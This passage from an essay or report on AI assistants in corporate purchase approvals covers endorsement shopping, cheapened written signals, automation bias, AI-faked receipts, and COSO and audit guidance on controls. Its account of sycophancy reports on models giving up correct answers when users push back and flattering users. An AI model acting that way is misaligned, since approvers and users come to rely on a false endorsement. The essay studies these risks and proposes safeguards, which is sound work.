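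She can also learn from each refusal, since an assistant usually gives its reasons. If it objects that she hasn't compared other products, she can add a vague sentence about knowing the market. If such changes raise the chance of an endorsement from 20% on the first attempt to 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% on the next four, they raise her chance of getting at least one endorsement in five attempts to 84%, even if the attempts are otherwise independent.

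| Ana's five attempts | Chance of at least one endorsement |
|---|---|
| The assistant always repeats its first answer | 20% |
| Half of improper requests are blatant and half borderline | 50% |
| Every answer is independent | 67% |
| Each rewording improves her odds | 84% |

Ana can also argue with the assistant in the old session instead of starting a new one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often openly available models drop a stated answer because the user objects. The behaviour was largely absent before the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant, and present in every version after them. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the assistant models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Ana would be making that kind of objection if she wrote, "I think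 the compatibility exception applies here."

The leading commercial models are more resistant, at least at first. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes repeating a series of challenges from October 2025 on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some withstood early challenges that had made their predecessors give way, but they remained vulnerable to later ones. This resistance helps against a requester who asks "are you sure?" once and gives up, but it helps less against one who has the time and motive to persist.

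### Opinion shopping

Accountants have long called a version of this problem opinion shopping. A company whose auditor objects to how it wants to report a transaction asks other firms for their views, then hires one that agrees. The new auditor may be sincere, because accounting rules leave room for judgement and honest firms can disagree. Investors then see a favourable opinion from a qualified auditor but don't learn that other firms would have refused to give it.

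US rules address this by making the search visible. A listed company that changes auditors must disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor and whether it consulted the new one beforehand about how to account for a particular transaction. Under US auditing standards, an accountant who gives such a second opinion should consult the company's existing auditor to learn facts the company may have left out.

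Ana's search is much easier. Changing auditors takes months and attracts attention, and a firm that gives a bad opinion can lose its licence or end up in court. Ana can get five opinions in a morning from assistants that face no such penalties. She may also have several assistants to choose from, one from her employer and others on her phone. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent for the die task after seeing how various agents had reported past rolls. People preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

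Even an innocent user may come to prefer an agreeable assistant. In three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 2,405 people read or held conversations with either a sycophantic model or one that was willing to disagree. They rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted that model more. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Knowing that the advice came from an AI did not protect participants either, since the effects were about the same when the researchers attributed identical text to a human.

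### The case for consultation

None of this is a reason to stop people from asking. Most requesters aren't trying to deceive anyone, and an early warning helps them. In the earlier example, one request in 250 got past Ben with a serious error. If Ana and her colleagues each ask the assistant once, correct or withdraw whatever it rejects, and the assistant misses 20% of the errors, the figure falls to one in 1,250. This assumes that Ben checks as carefully as before and that the assistant is as likely to catch the errors he misses as any others, but the rate could be well above one in 1,250 and still be an improvement.

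Asking the AI first can also discourage weak requests. Ana may not have realised that the policy requires a comparison of products. Once the AI tells her, she has to compare them, give up the purchase or deliberately mislead Ben, and many people who would send a careless request wouldn't knowingly deceive a colleague. If the company keeps a copy of the warning, she also can't claim later that she didn't know.

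Asking one's own AI whether a request is proper helps only if the assistant will disagree with the requester. In one experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the damage, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model's answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. In Ana's case, that person might be the supplier whose offer she never sought. The experiment suggests that a flattering assistant leaves people less inclined to doubt themselves than a candid one would. It had no group that consulted nobody, so it cannot establish that a candid assistant is better than none.

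A company can keep most of the benefit by controlling what happens to the answers.

The company can log every query to its assistant, so that anyone who sees four refusals and one endorsement can discount the endorsement. Disclosure rules for companies that change auditors work in roughly the same way. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, and the company would lack that advantage if Ana sounded out a friend in the corridor. But the log covers only the company's own assistant, and she can still rehearse on her phone. Logging may also deter the people whom consultation helps most, because an honest beginner who asks six clumsy questions can look like a schemer. They would have less to fear if auditors could read the log but neither Ben nor Ana's manager could.

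The purchasing department can write a standard question for everyone to use. Ana then can't reword it, but the choice of wording becomes more important. In Parikh's tests, models agreed with 71% of the options when the user asked "Should I go with" one of them, and with 31% when the user named both options and asked whether one was better. A good standard question would therefore ask what other products the requester considered, as well as whether to go ahead with this one. Ana still supplies the facts, so if she falsely writes that no rival product works, the AI will base its answer on that description.

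One rule is to keep the assistant's verdict out of the approval file. Ana may ask the assistant anything, as often as she likes, but Ben receives only the request and the source evidence. If her fifth attempt gets a favorable answer by chance, she can't use it as an endorsement. The rule doesn't stop her from using the assistant's objections to make her request more persuasive, though how much that sways approvers is a separate question. It also withholds useful information from Ben, since the verdict from a single compulsory query would have helped him.

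These measures are partly substitutes. If the verdict never reaches Ben, the company has less need to watch how Ana obtained it and can let her ask in private, which suits the honest beginner. If the company wants Ben to have a verdict, it should run the check itself when Ana submits the request, using its own question and, where possible, records taken directly from the supplier. It should send Ben the result either way, so that Ana can't discard a refusal. The check could still repeat her assistant's mistakes, depending on which model runs it and what that model reads.

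## What a written justification tells the approver

No matter how Ana used her assistant, Ben receives a file containing her justification and some source evidence. AI can improve the wording of every sentence in the justification, but Ben can check only some of those sentences against records that Ana did not write.

| Ana's statement | Record she did not write | What Ben learns from the record |
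|---|---|---|
| The price is $48,000 | The supplier's quotation | Whether she copied the price correctly, but not whether it is a good price |
| The company already owns equipment from this maker | The asset register | Whether the statement is true |
| No other supplier's product works with that equipment | Rival makers' specifications | One compatible rival refutes the statement, but no single specification proves it |
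| Production will stop in March without the purchase | The production schedule, unless Ana's team writes it | Whether March is a busy month, but not whether work would stop |
| This supplier is the best choice | None | Nothing |

The exemption from bidding depends on the third statement, which is much harder to check than the first two. To check a claim that something does not exist, Ben has to search for it. He may be less inclined to do so when the paragraph opens with an accurate price and a real asset number.

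*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants who work with AI. The procedure keeps source checking separate from the rationale because a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims, and because the likelihood a model assigns to its words is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct.

The justification is still useful because it shows Ben what to look up. He also used to learn something from the care that had gone into it.

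### Why effort carried information

In the standard economic account of signalling, which Michael Spence published in 1973, an action reveals a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have that quality than for people who lack it.

Suppose a requester will spend up to an hour to get a purchase approved. If she has already compared the products, writing a careful justification takes her 20 minutes, because she only has to set down what she knows. If she hasn't, it takes 90 minutes, because she must either do the comparison or invent details that fit together. Writing v for the most time she would spend, the condition for an informative signal is

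cost for a sound request < v < cost for a weak request

or 20 < 60 < 90. Only people with sound requests then write careful justifications, and Ben can rely on the care even if he understands nothing about the equipment. If an assistant cuts both costs to three minutes, everyone sends a careful justification and its quality tells him nothing.

In practice, some sound requests have careless justifications and some improper ones have careful justifications. Suppose one request in ten is improper, and that 80% of sound requests and 20% of improper ones come with careful justifications. Then 2.7% of the carefully justified requests are improper, compared with 31% of the rest. If AI assistants raise the two shares to 98% and 95%, the improper proportion of carefully justified requests rises to 9.7%, almost the 10% the approver would have assumed without reading anything. A careless justification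 is still a warning sign, but only about one request in 43 now has one.

If Ben notices the change, he has lost a source of information but can look for another. Otherwise, he will assume that 2.7% of the requests are improper when the true figure is more than three times as high.

### Evidence from job applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a loss of this kind on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with each bid for a short job. They used data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An AI model graded about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine criteria, with double weight on the five that concerned the specific job, such as whether the worker understood the task. A proposal scored zero on those five if it nearly duplicated another by the same worker. Click records showed how long most workers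 had spent reading the job post and writing the proposal.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. From late March 2024, the same relative improvement was worth $14.85.

Employers had reason to care less about how well a proposal was tailored. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. In the later period, time spent still predicted a five-star rating, but employers couldn't see it, and a proposal's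 score no longer predicted the outcome. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a good proposal from a bad one, but they learned little from the difference about how the job would turn out.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, whereas the fall from $25.67 to $14.85 suggests that the real market had lost only part of it by 2024.

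Other studies agree that AI helps weaker writers most, but disagree on whether employers respond to the improvement. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also used data from Freelancer.com, found that access to the writing tool made employers more likely to respond. *Labor market signals* (2026) found no increase in interview invitations, because AI mainly improved standardised parts of the cover letter that had little influence on recruiters. If approvals are similar, an AI-improved paragraph about compatibility is more likely to mislead Ben than an AI-improved opening, which would probably have little influence on his decision.

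The economist Bo Cowgill, a guest on Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can also make signals more informative, depending on who gains most from it. Purchase requests could become more informative if an assistant turned real test results into an excellent file but could do little for a requester who had none. An internal request can also contain many more facts that the reader could check than the proposals on Freelancer.com, which averaged about 90 words before ChatGPT and usually took less than two minutes.

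Internal approval differs from hiring in other ways that should make Ben's loss smaller. More than 99.9% of the applications came from people who had never worked for that employer, whereas Ben knows Ana and can look up how her last five purchases turned out. Ben also only has to decide whether one request meets a standard, while the employer has to rank dozens of applicants.

The loss is worse for Ben's company because it gets no discount to offset a bad purchase. The simulated employers ended up slightly better off, because workers who could no longer stand out in writing competed on price and average wages fell by 5%.

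In a Tuck School of Business article, Galdin suggests that employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest, and also mentions live tests. Ben could ask Ana to explain the compatibility problem over the phone, or approve one unit before she orders the others. Both are harder for a requester who has not done the work, even with an AI assistant.

### How people review AI-written reasons

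If Ben discounts good writing, he loses only information. But experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, suggest that many people don't discount it. Most of these experiments show people a recommendation they know comes from an AI, so the findings apply best when Ben receives an AI's verdict or summary, and less directly when an assistant has only drafted Ana's text.

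*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to Ben's work. In it, 228 people screened 48 entries to a health contest run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Of the screeners, 72 counted as experts because they worked for the programme, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Screeners made some decisions without AI help, some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and written reasons. The reasons made no significant difference when the AI applied objective criteria. On subjective criteria, they made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation, and experts were no more resistant than the others.

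A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and concludes that AI recommendations improved screening decisions, but that adding written reasons did not improve them further. A newer version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and that the written reasons led screeners to drop justified objections to bad advice.

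The screeners' typical mistake was to reject a promising entry because the AI had argued against it. An assistant that argues for Ana's purchase would instead push Ben towards approving a purchase he should reject, and the experiment doesn't show that people are swayed as easily in that direction.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive writing led to worse decisions. They asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with help from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. Written explanations led people to follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. The most persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, but that result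 came from an exploratory analysis.

Written reasons can also lead readers to neglect what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), an experiment on hiring decisions with about 750 people, found that seeing an AI's reasoning made people trust it more but use less of the knowledge only they had. Ben might give too little weight to the planned closure of the workshop, which Ana's file doesn't mention.

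*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a study closer to accounting, examined an AI agent that wrote reasons for overruling a fraud-detection program. The reasons were coherent, which created misplaced confidence, but their coherence was not evidence that the agent had judged better than the program.

However, many experiments on automation bias use participants with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The four that did not find the bias all tested experts on the sort of task they do at work, and the studies that did find it under those conditions found much weaker effects.

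Ben does this for a living and puts his name to the result, so he is probably harder to sway than Marusich and colleagues' participants. But experts can be swayed too. Lane and colleagues' experts were swayed as much as the volunteers were, and DHInsights (2026) reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when family doctors and laypeople judged skin lesions. None of these experiments asked accountants or managers to approve a payment, so we can only guess how large the effect on Ben would be.

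Two remedies have some support. Marusich and colleagues cite tests by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent disclaimer tended to help people rely on AI when they should, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that this may not carry over to accounting, where compulsory checks can become a formality or make people cling to a mistaken first view.

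The layout of the approval form may matter as much as any warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many approval systems let the approver accept with one click but require a written reason for a refusal. If Ben has 20 requests waiting, that difference favours approving Ana's, whatever her justification says.

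### More requests and less time for each

Making requests easier to write can also weaken approval by increasing their number. On Freelancer.com, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and employers ignored more of them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 after.

Ben has to answer every request. Suppose he has five hours a week for approvals and receives 20 requests, which gives him 15 minutes for each. He spends four minutes reading, three comparing the text with the quotation and eight searching for rival products. If requests grew as fast as applications did on Freelancer.com, he would receive about 43 and have seven minutes for each. He could still read and compare, but he would have no time to search, which is the only step that could reveal the $39,000 alternative.

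Requests inside a company will probably grow more slowly. Much of the increase on Freelancer.com came from new applicants, while applications per worker rose only from 10.4 to 12.8, over a slightly shorter period. A company's staff doesn't suddenly double, and budgets limit what people can ask for. If Ben's requests rose by a third, to about 27, he would have 11 minutes for each, and his search time would fall from eight minutes to four.

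Longer files could use up some of Ben's search time. Proposals from Freelancer.com's AI tool averaged 155 words, compared with 89 for proposals written before ChatGPT. If Ben's reading time grew from four minutes to six, he would have two minutes left to search.

Better requests also give Ben less reason to check them, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that human checkers become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable. If Ben reviews 27 requests a week and one in 50 contains a serious error, he will see one about every two weeks. If AI assistants reduce the rate to one in 200, he will see one about every seven weeks, and most of his checks will seem like a waste of time.

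Ben can save some time by letting a fixed rule decide routine purchases from matching records. In the worst case of 43 requests, if the rule handled half, he would have almost 14 minutes for each of the rest. The rule must not depend on Ana's description of her purchase as routine.

### False supporting documents

So far, we have assumed that the source evidence is genuine. People have long faked it with scissors or image editors, or by inventing companies to issue invoices, as Thornton et al. describe in *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*. Image generators now let anyone produce a convincing receipt in seconds.

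The best available figures come from AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims and so gains from concern about fakes. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, AI-made receipts accounted for none of the fraudulent documents that AppZen flagged in March 2025 and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. ICAEW (2025), a British accountancy body, puts the share at about 14% for September 2025.

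PYMNTS's headline overstates the data. The 70.8% is a share of the fake documents that AppZen caught. It leaves out fakes that the software missed and fraud that involves no fake documents, such as expensing a family dinner with a real receipt. The share could also rise without any increase in fraud if people who used to edit templates switched to AI. AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma told Treasury News Network that fake receipts were still "an extremely small percentage" of all the receipts employees submit.

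The amounts are also small. AppZen counted 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, totaling $148,143, or about $100 a receipt and $850 a company. Verma believes employees deliberately keep the sums below the limit for automatic approval. If so, most of these receipts were meant for claims that no human approver would read.

*Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense Receipts* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey for Emburse, which also sells expense software, in which four in ten US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. PYMNTS breaks this down into 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who recreated a lost receipt. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with AppZen's average of about four culprits per company, even if its software misses most fakes. In another vendor's survey, described in Accounting Today,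 about one person in ten knew of such fakes in their own organisation. AppZen's data are better evidence of a change in how people forge receipts than these surveys are of how many people do it.

Expense receipts are easy to fake because the employee has already paid and only the employee deals with the seller. Ana's $48,000 quotation is riskier to forge because the company will pay the supplier directly, and an invoice for a different amount would expose her. A fake $55,000 quotation from a rival would serve her better, because it would make her own supplier look cheap. The company would never order from the rival, so no invoice or delivery would later contradict the document.

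Whether a document counts as source evidence therefore depends partly on how it reached Ben. Ana could have altered a PDF that she attached, and AI has made such changes easier. She doesn't handle a quotation that the supplier sends straight to the purchasing department, or a payment record that comes directly from the card company. Ben can also phone the rival, using a number he has looked up himself.

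### Making the file easier to check

AI-written files can also be better than the ones they replace. Many justifications used to be just a phrase such as "preferred supplier", and Ben had to ask for the rest by email. An assistant can read the policy, ask Ana for everything the policy requires, attach the records and mark which page supports which statement. A file this thorough might save Ben more time than the extra requests take.

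The benefit depends on how hard the file is to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer to a reading exercise by examining its explanation or doing the exercise themselves. Both were equally difficult, and people tended to accept the answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the whole task. Ben needs only a minute to check a link to the line in a rival's specification that rules it out, but two pages of argument about compatibility are nearly as hard to assess as the original question.

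One way to get that kind of file is to replace most of the narrative with structured fields. The form could take the price from the supplier's submission and the existing equipment from the asset register. It could require Ana to list each alternative she considered, with its price and a link to the specification that excludes it, or to enter "none". The approver would then notice a missing comparison, which is easy to overlook in a smooth paragraph. Ana could still lie, but she would have to state the lie explicitly, and Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat less when they must do that.

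Ana's assistant can fill in the fields too, and it may list a competing product that plainly doesn't work while leaving out the one that does. For large purchases, someone other than Ana should therefore name at least one product for her to rule out. That person might be a buyer in the purchasing department, or Ben after a short search.

The order in which Ben reads the file also matters. Before showing him Ana's narrative, the system could show him the fields and linked records and ask him to choose "approve", "refuse" or "need more" and note his main doubt. He could change his answer after reading the narrative, but the system would keep both answers and ask which record changed his mind. Approving and refusing should take the same number of clicks and the same amount of writing.

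If the provisional view takes three minutes per request, it would use 81 of Ben's 300 minutes in a week with 27 requests. Restricting it to exceptions, perhaps six a week, would cut that to 18 minutes. The company could also use the system's log to check whether the step had become a formality. If Ben enters "approve" within five seconds on nearly every request, he isn't forming a view. If he often moves from "refuse" to "approve" after reading the narrative but can't name a record that persuaded him, the writing itself is probably persuading him. The company could test this by hiding the narrative from approvers on a random half of requests and comparing how many bad purchases are later found in each half.

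## What control and audit standards require of an approval

Ben's company can redesign its approval form as it likes, but outside auditors also test whether his approvals work. Regulators and professional bodies publish texts on how such controls should operate. Some are binding, some are official guidance and others are only advice. Many were written before office workers had AI assistants.

### The general rules

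COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013) divides internal control into five components and 17 principles. Under principle 10, an organisation should choose control activities that reduce its risks to an acceptable level. As part of this, management should segregate incompatible duties or, where that is impractical, use another control. The framework is advice from a private body, but US rules require the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting against a recognised framework, and most choose this one.

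The Green Book applies the same principle to US federal agencies, and a 1982 statute makes the Green Book binding on them. Its section on segregation of duties divides duties much as accountants do and, like NIST's AC-5, concerns who holds which duty.

Principle 10 as a whole requires more, because a control satisfies it only by reducing a risk. If Ben approves requests without reading them, the company has separated the duties but hardly reduced any risk.

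The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards that bind the auditors of US listed companies, but not the companies themselves. Under AS 2201, the standard on auditing internal control, an auditor tests both the design of a control and its operation. The design is adequate if the control would prevent or catch a material error or fraud when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. The control operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way. Even if Ben reads every page Ana sends, he might lack real authority if he reports to her, and he might lack competence if he knows nothing about the equipment.

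An auditor can ask people about a control, watch them perform it, inspect the documents or repeat the control independently. AS 2201 lists these tests in order of the evidence they usually produce, from least to most, and asking is never enough by itself.

Looking for Ben's signature is a weak form of document inspection. In its first standard on internal control, issued in 2004 and since replaced, the PCAOB warned that a signature on a bundle of payment papers does not prove that the signer read them carefully, or at all. The auditor may therefore have to repeat the check, for instance by comparing the prices again. PCAOB staff gave similar guidance in a 2013 practice alert, saying that confirming that somebody signed off a review provides little or no evidence, on its own, that the review was effective.

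The alert also lists factors that affect whether a review is precise enough to catch an error that matters, including how detailed the figures are, how well the reviewer can predict them, and how big a difference triggers an investigation. Ana's purchase costs $9,000, or 23%, more than the rival's product. A manager who reviews only the department's monthly spending of $1.2 million will probably not notice the difference, which is less than 1% of the total. Ben will catch it if he compares each price with the cheapest alternative and investigates any gap above 10%, but not if his threshold is 25%. No threshold will help if everything he knows about prices comes from Ana's file.

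AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, deals with this dependence on one source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and originals are more reliable than copies. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the standard also covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gave its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and consider whether the company could have altered it. A quotation that Ana downloaded and attached herself raises the same concern. AS 1105 does not bind Ben, but he would do well to ask the same questions before he approves.

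Financial auditors may still take little interest in Ana's case. The company's accounts correctly show the $48,000 it agreed to pay and paid, even though it could have spent $39,000. A purchase that breaks the bidding policy may be an unauthorised expenditure, which controls over financial reporting should prevent, but one purchase of this size would rarely be material to a large company. COSO's framework also covers operations and compliance, so internal auditors have more reason to pursue the wasted $9,000. In government, the bodies that audit public spending also have more reason to pursue such waste.

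### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, applies the 2013 principles to systems like Ana's assistant. It sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does, such as extracting data, posting transactions, producing forecasts or working with a person through chat. The document is advisory, and its disclaimer describes it as general information that does not replace professional advice.

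Its starting point is that generative AI can be confidently wrong, so controls should treat its outputs as "claims requiring validation". Human checking should be proportionate to the risk. If Ana's assistant writes that no rival product works with the company's equipment, Ben should ask for the same evidence he would need if Ana had told him so herself.

COSO also suggests separating AI assistance from authoritative decisions in areas of significant impact, such as legal or regulatory matters. For example, Ana's assistant could compare two products, but a person would decide whether she may skip the bidding. This protects the company only if that person judges the request rather than just signing off on it.

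Another recommendation is to segregate duties over the AI itself, so that the people who can change its settings do not also approve or review its outputs. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a record of the change and a check of sample entries afterwards. Otherwise a clerk could lower the threshold from, say, 95% to 60%, let a false entry through and then sign it off as the reviewer.

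For forecasts and other matters of judgement, COSO calls for qualified reviewers, citations for all material outputs and a record of contrary information when reviewers disagree. Such a record would be valuable in an approval file. If a buyer in the purchasing department doubted Ana's claim about compatibility, Ben should see the doubt as well as the final wording. It would also be sensible to require Ana to pass on her assistant's objections, so that Ben would see four refusals along with one favourable answer. The recommendation doesn't cover those objections, however, because it concerns disagreement among reviewers and Ana's assistant is not one of Ben's reviewers.

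The guidance also recommends multi-model validation, which means comparing an output with the outputs of independent AI models or with a fixed algorithm. How much this helps Ben depends on whether the models really are independent and whether the second one has any information about rival products.

A comparison needs outside information, as an example from marketing shows. A company used AI to summarise its competitors' product launches. When one of its data sources stopped updating, the summaries left out a major competitor's new product, and a reader could not have spotted the omission from the summary alone. The company then set up automatic checks that its sources were up to date, added other data feeds and had people review the summaries it used for important decisions. Ben faces a similar omission in Ana's file, but somebody may have made it on purpose.

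Some of the measures COSO proposes would not reveal a rubber stamp. One is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, which would be 100% even if Ben approved everything unread. Others, such as how often reviewers override a result or correct a summary, are better because they record whether the review changed anything. However, a low correction rate could mean either that the summaries are good or that nobody is checking them.

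### Whether Ben relies on AI

The guidance's definition of reliance is its most useful part for Ben's approval. Management relies on AI under this definition when it depends on the output "as part of the evidence" that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice.

COSO illustrates the definition with an AI that matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. Management relies on the AI if it approves the entries using only the AI's output. There is no reliance if the AI only suggests matches and the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all the items or a sample of them and documents the review, even if the AI's matches would be the same in both cases.

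When a company relies on the AI's output, it should document the prompt, settings and model version. It should also explain how it chose any samples, show how it resolved exceptions and keep enough evidence to support the control. If the company doesn't rely on the output because a person has redone the work, it may need less evidence about the AI.

Strictly, the definition covers only controls over financial reporting, but the same test is useful for any approval. The result for Ana's purchase depends on what Ben does before he approves it:

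| What Ben does | Does he rely on AI? | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks Ana's claims against the supplier's original quotation, the asset register and rivals' specifications | No | What he checked and what he found |
| Accepts the attached answer, "complies", instead of applying the policy himself | Yes | The prompt, settings and model version, which may exist only in Ana's account |
| Reads only a summary that the company's AI made from the file | Yes | The same details, which the company can record automatically |
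| Reads only the paragraph that Ana's assistant drafted | Arguable | Depends on whether the paragraph counts as AI output or as Ana's statement |

Whether the drafted paragraph counts as AI output or as Ana's statement is arguable, because an AI system generated the words but Ana edited them and submitted them as her own. If it is AI output, the company should have a record of the session, which may have taken place on her phone. If it is her statement, Ben has approved the purchase based on the requester's own claim. Either way, he has no independent evidence that the rival product doesn't work.

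Ben often won't know whether an assistant wrote the paragraph. Ana could tell him, but the people Ben most needs to worry about are the least likely to say so. It is more practical to require the same evidence for important claims no matter who wrote them, and to ask about prompts and model versions only when an AI's verdict or summary influenced the decision.

Checking a sample, which is enough in the journal-matching example, works less well for exceptions like Ana's. Suppose one AI system makes thousands of matches and gets 2% of them wrong. A random sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one error:

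1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70

The company can trace one error to a fault that affects many other entries, such as a mistake with foreign currencies. But if Ben thoroughly checks five purchases and finds them sound, he knows little about Ana's, because different people chose the facts in those files. Sampling can show how often requesters leave out alternatives, but it can't show whether Ana did.

### The gap between the two sets of rules

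COSO says that segregation of duties controls are still necessary in ERP systems, the software many companies use to run purchasing and accounts, but it does not repeat the established guidance on them. A company therefore has to combine the older rules about people with the newer advice about AI. Ana's purchase can satisfy both even if nobody checks her main claim.

The ordinary rule requires the requester and the approver to be different people, and Ana and Ben are. The newer advice is to separate configuring an AI from reviewing its output. Ana arguably configures her assistant each time she tells it what to write, since COSO treats prompts as part of an AI system's configuration, but Ben reviews the result, so this separation holds too. Neither rule prevents Ana from choosing what information her assistant gets and sending Ben only the answer she prefers.

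COSO's advice on chat-based tools is the closest to Ana's case. It describes these tools as often the easiest way to start using AI and the least formally governed, and warns that people may rely on their output without verifying it. It recommends training, logs of prompts and outputs, and verification before any output goes into an official record. Ana's justification enters an official record when she submits it, so somebody should verify it before then.

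Ana could do this verification herself, because COSO does not require a different person to do it. Its example of this type of use is a programmer who has AI write code and then reviews it. A programmer usually wants the code to work and will often find out if it doesn't. Ana, however, wants her purchase approved, and the company may never learn that a cheaper product would have worked. She could catch a wrong model number, but she has little reason to look for a fact that would get her request rejected.

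Several conclusions follow from the principles. Ben should not treat "complies" as a fact. Ana's review of her assistant's work cannot replace his, since COSO regards the competence and independence of reviewers as critical when AI output informs important decisions. If the company runs its own AI check on purchases, Ana should not be able to change its instructions. The company should also consider her assistant when it assesses fraud risk. COSO lists deepfakes, synthetic records and carefully worded prompts that manipulate a model among the new methods of fraud, and a leading question to a purchasing assistant is a mild form of such a prompt.

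The guidance generally supports using AI and calls for documentation that provides "traceability, not paperwork", so it should not be read as banning AI-written justifications. It also does not imply that Ben must search for rivals on every purchase, since the amount of checking depends on the risk. Ana has no clear duty to reveal how many times she asked. A company that wants these rules has to write them itself.

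### Standards for auditors' own use of AI

Other audit bodies have dealt with AI mainly as a tool for auditors. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance that describes a hypothetical AI tool for choosing which accounting entries to test and advises auditors on documenting such tools. PCAOB staff reported in 2024 that the audit firms they spoke to stressed human involvement when using generative AI. Neither text creates new requirements. They are relevant to Ben only by analogy, because an auditor who accepts a tool's selection of risky entries is also affected by what the tool left out.

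ISA 500, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), binds auditors in countries that have adopted it. It requires them to consider whether the information they use as evidence is relevant and reliable. When that information comes from the company they are auditing, they must evaluate whether it is reliable enough, including by checking its accuracy and completeness where necessary. Ana's file is incomplete because it leaves out the $39,000 alternative.

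The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, come nearest to a general rule against checking one's own work. They presume that an internal auditor's objectivity is impaired when the auditor gives assurance on an activity for which he or she was responsible in the previous 12 months. This rule binds audit departments that follow the standards, and it concerns auditors rather than requesters, but the reasoning also applies to Ana. She is responsible for the request and for what the assistant knows about it, so a favourable answer from the assistant is closer to an assessment of her own work than to a second opinion.

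The board of a UK listed company may also have to declare whether the company's material controls are effective. The FRC's Corporate Governance Code asks for this declaration for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, though companies may depart from the Code if they explain why. One $48,000 purchase wouldn't be material, but a system that let hundreds of exceptions through on unverified AI text might be.

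### What financial regulators expect

If Ana and Ben worked for a British bank or insurer, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) expectations would also matter. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its work with the industry and firms' tests of AI. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a report from the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They are official guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, and firms should expect more scrutiny of their AI use and have evidence ready.

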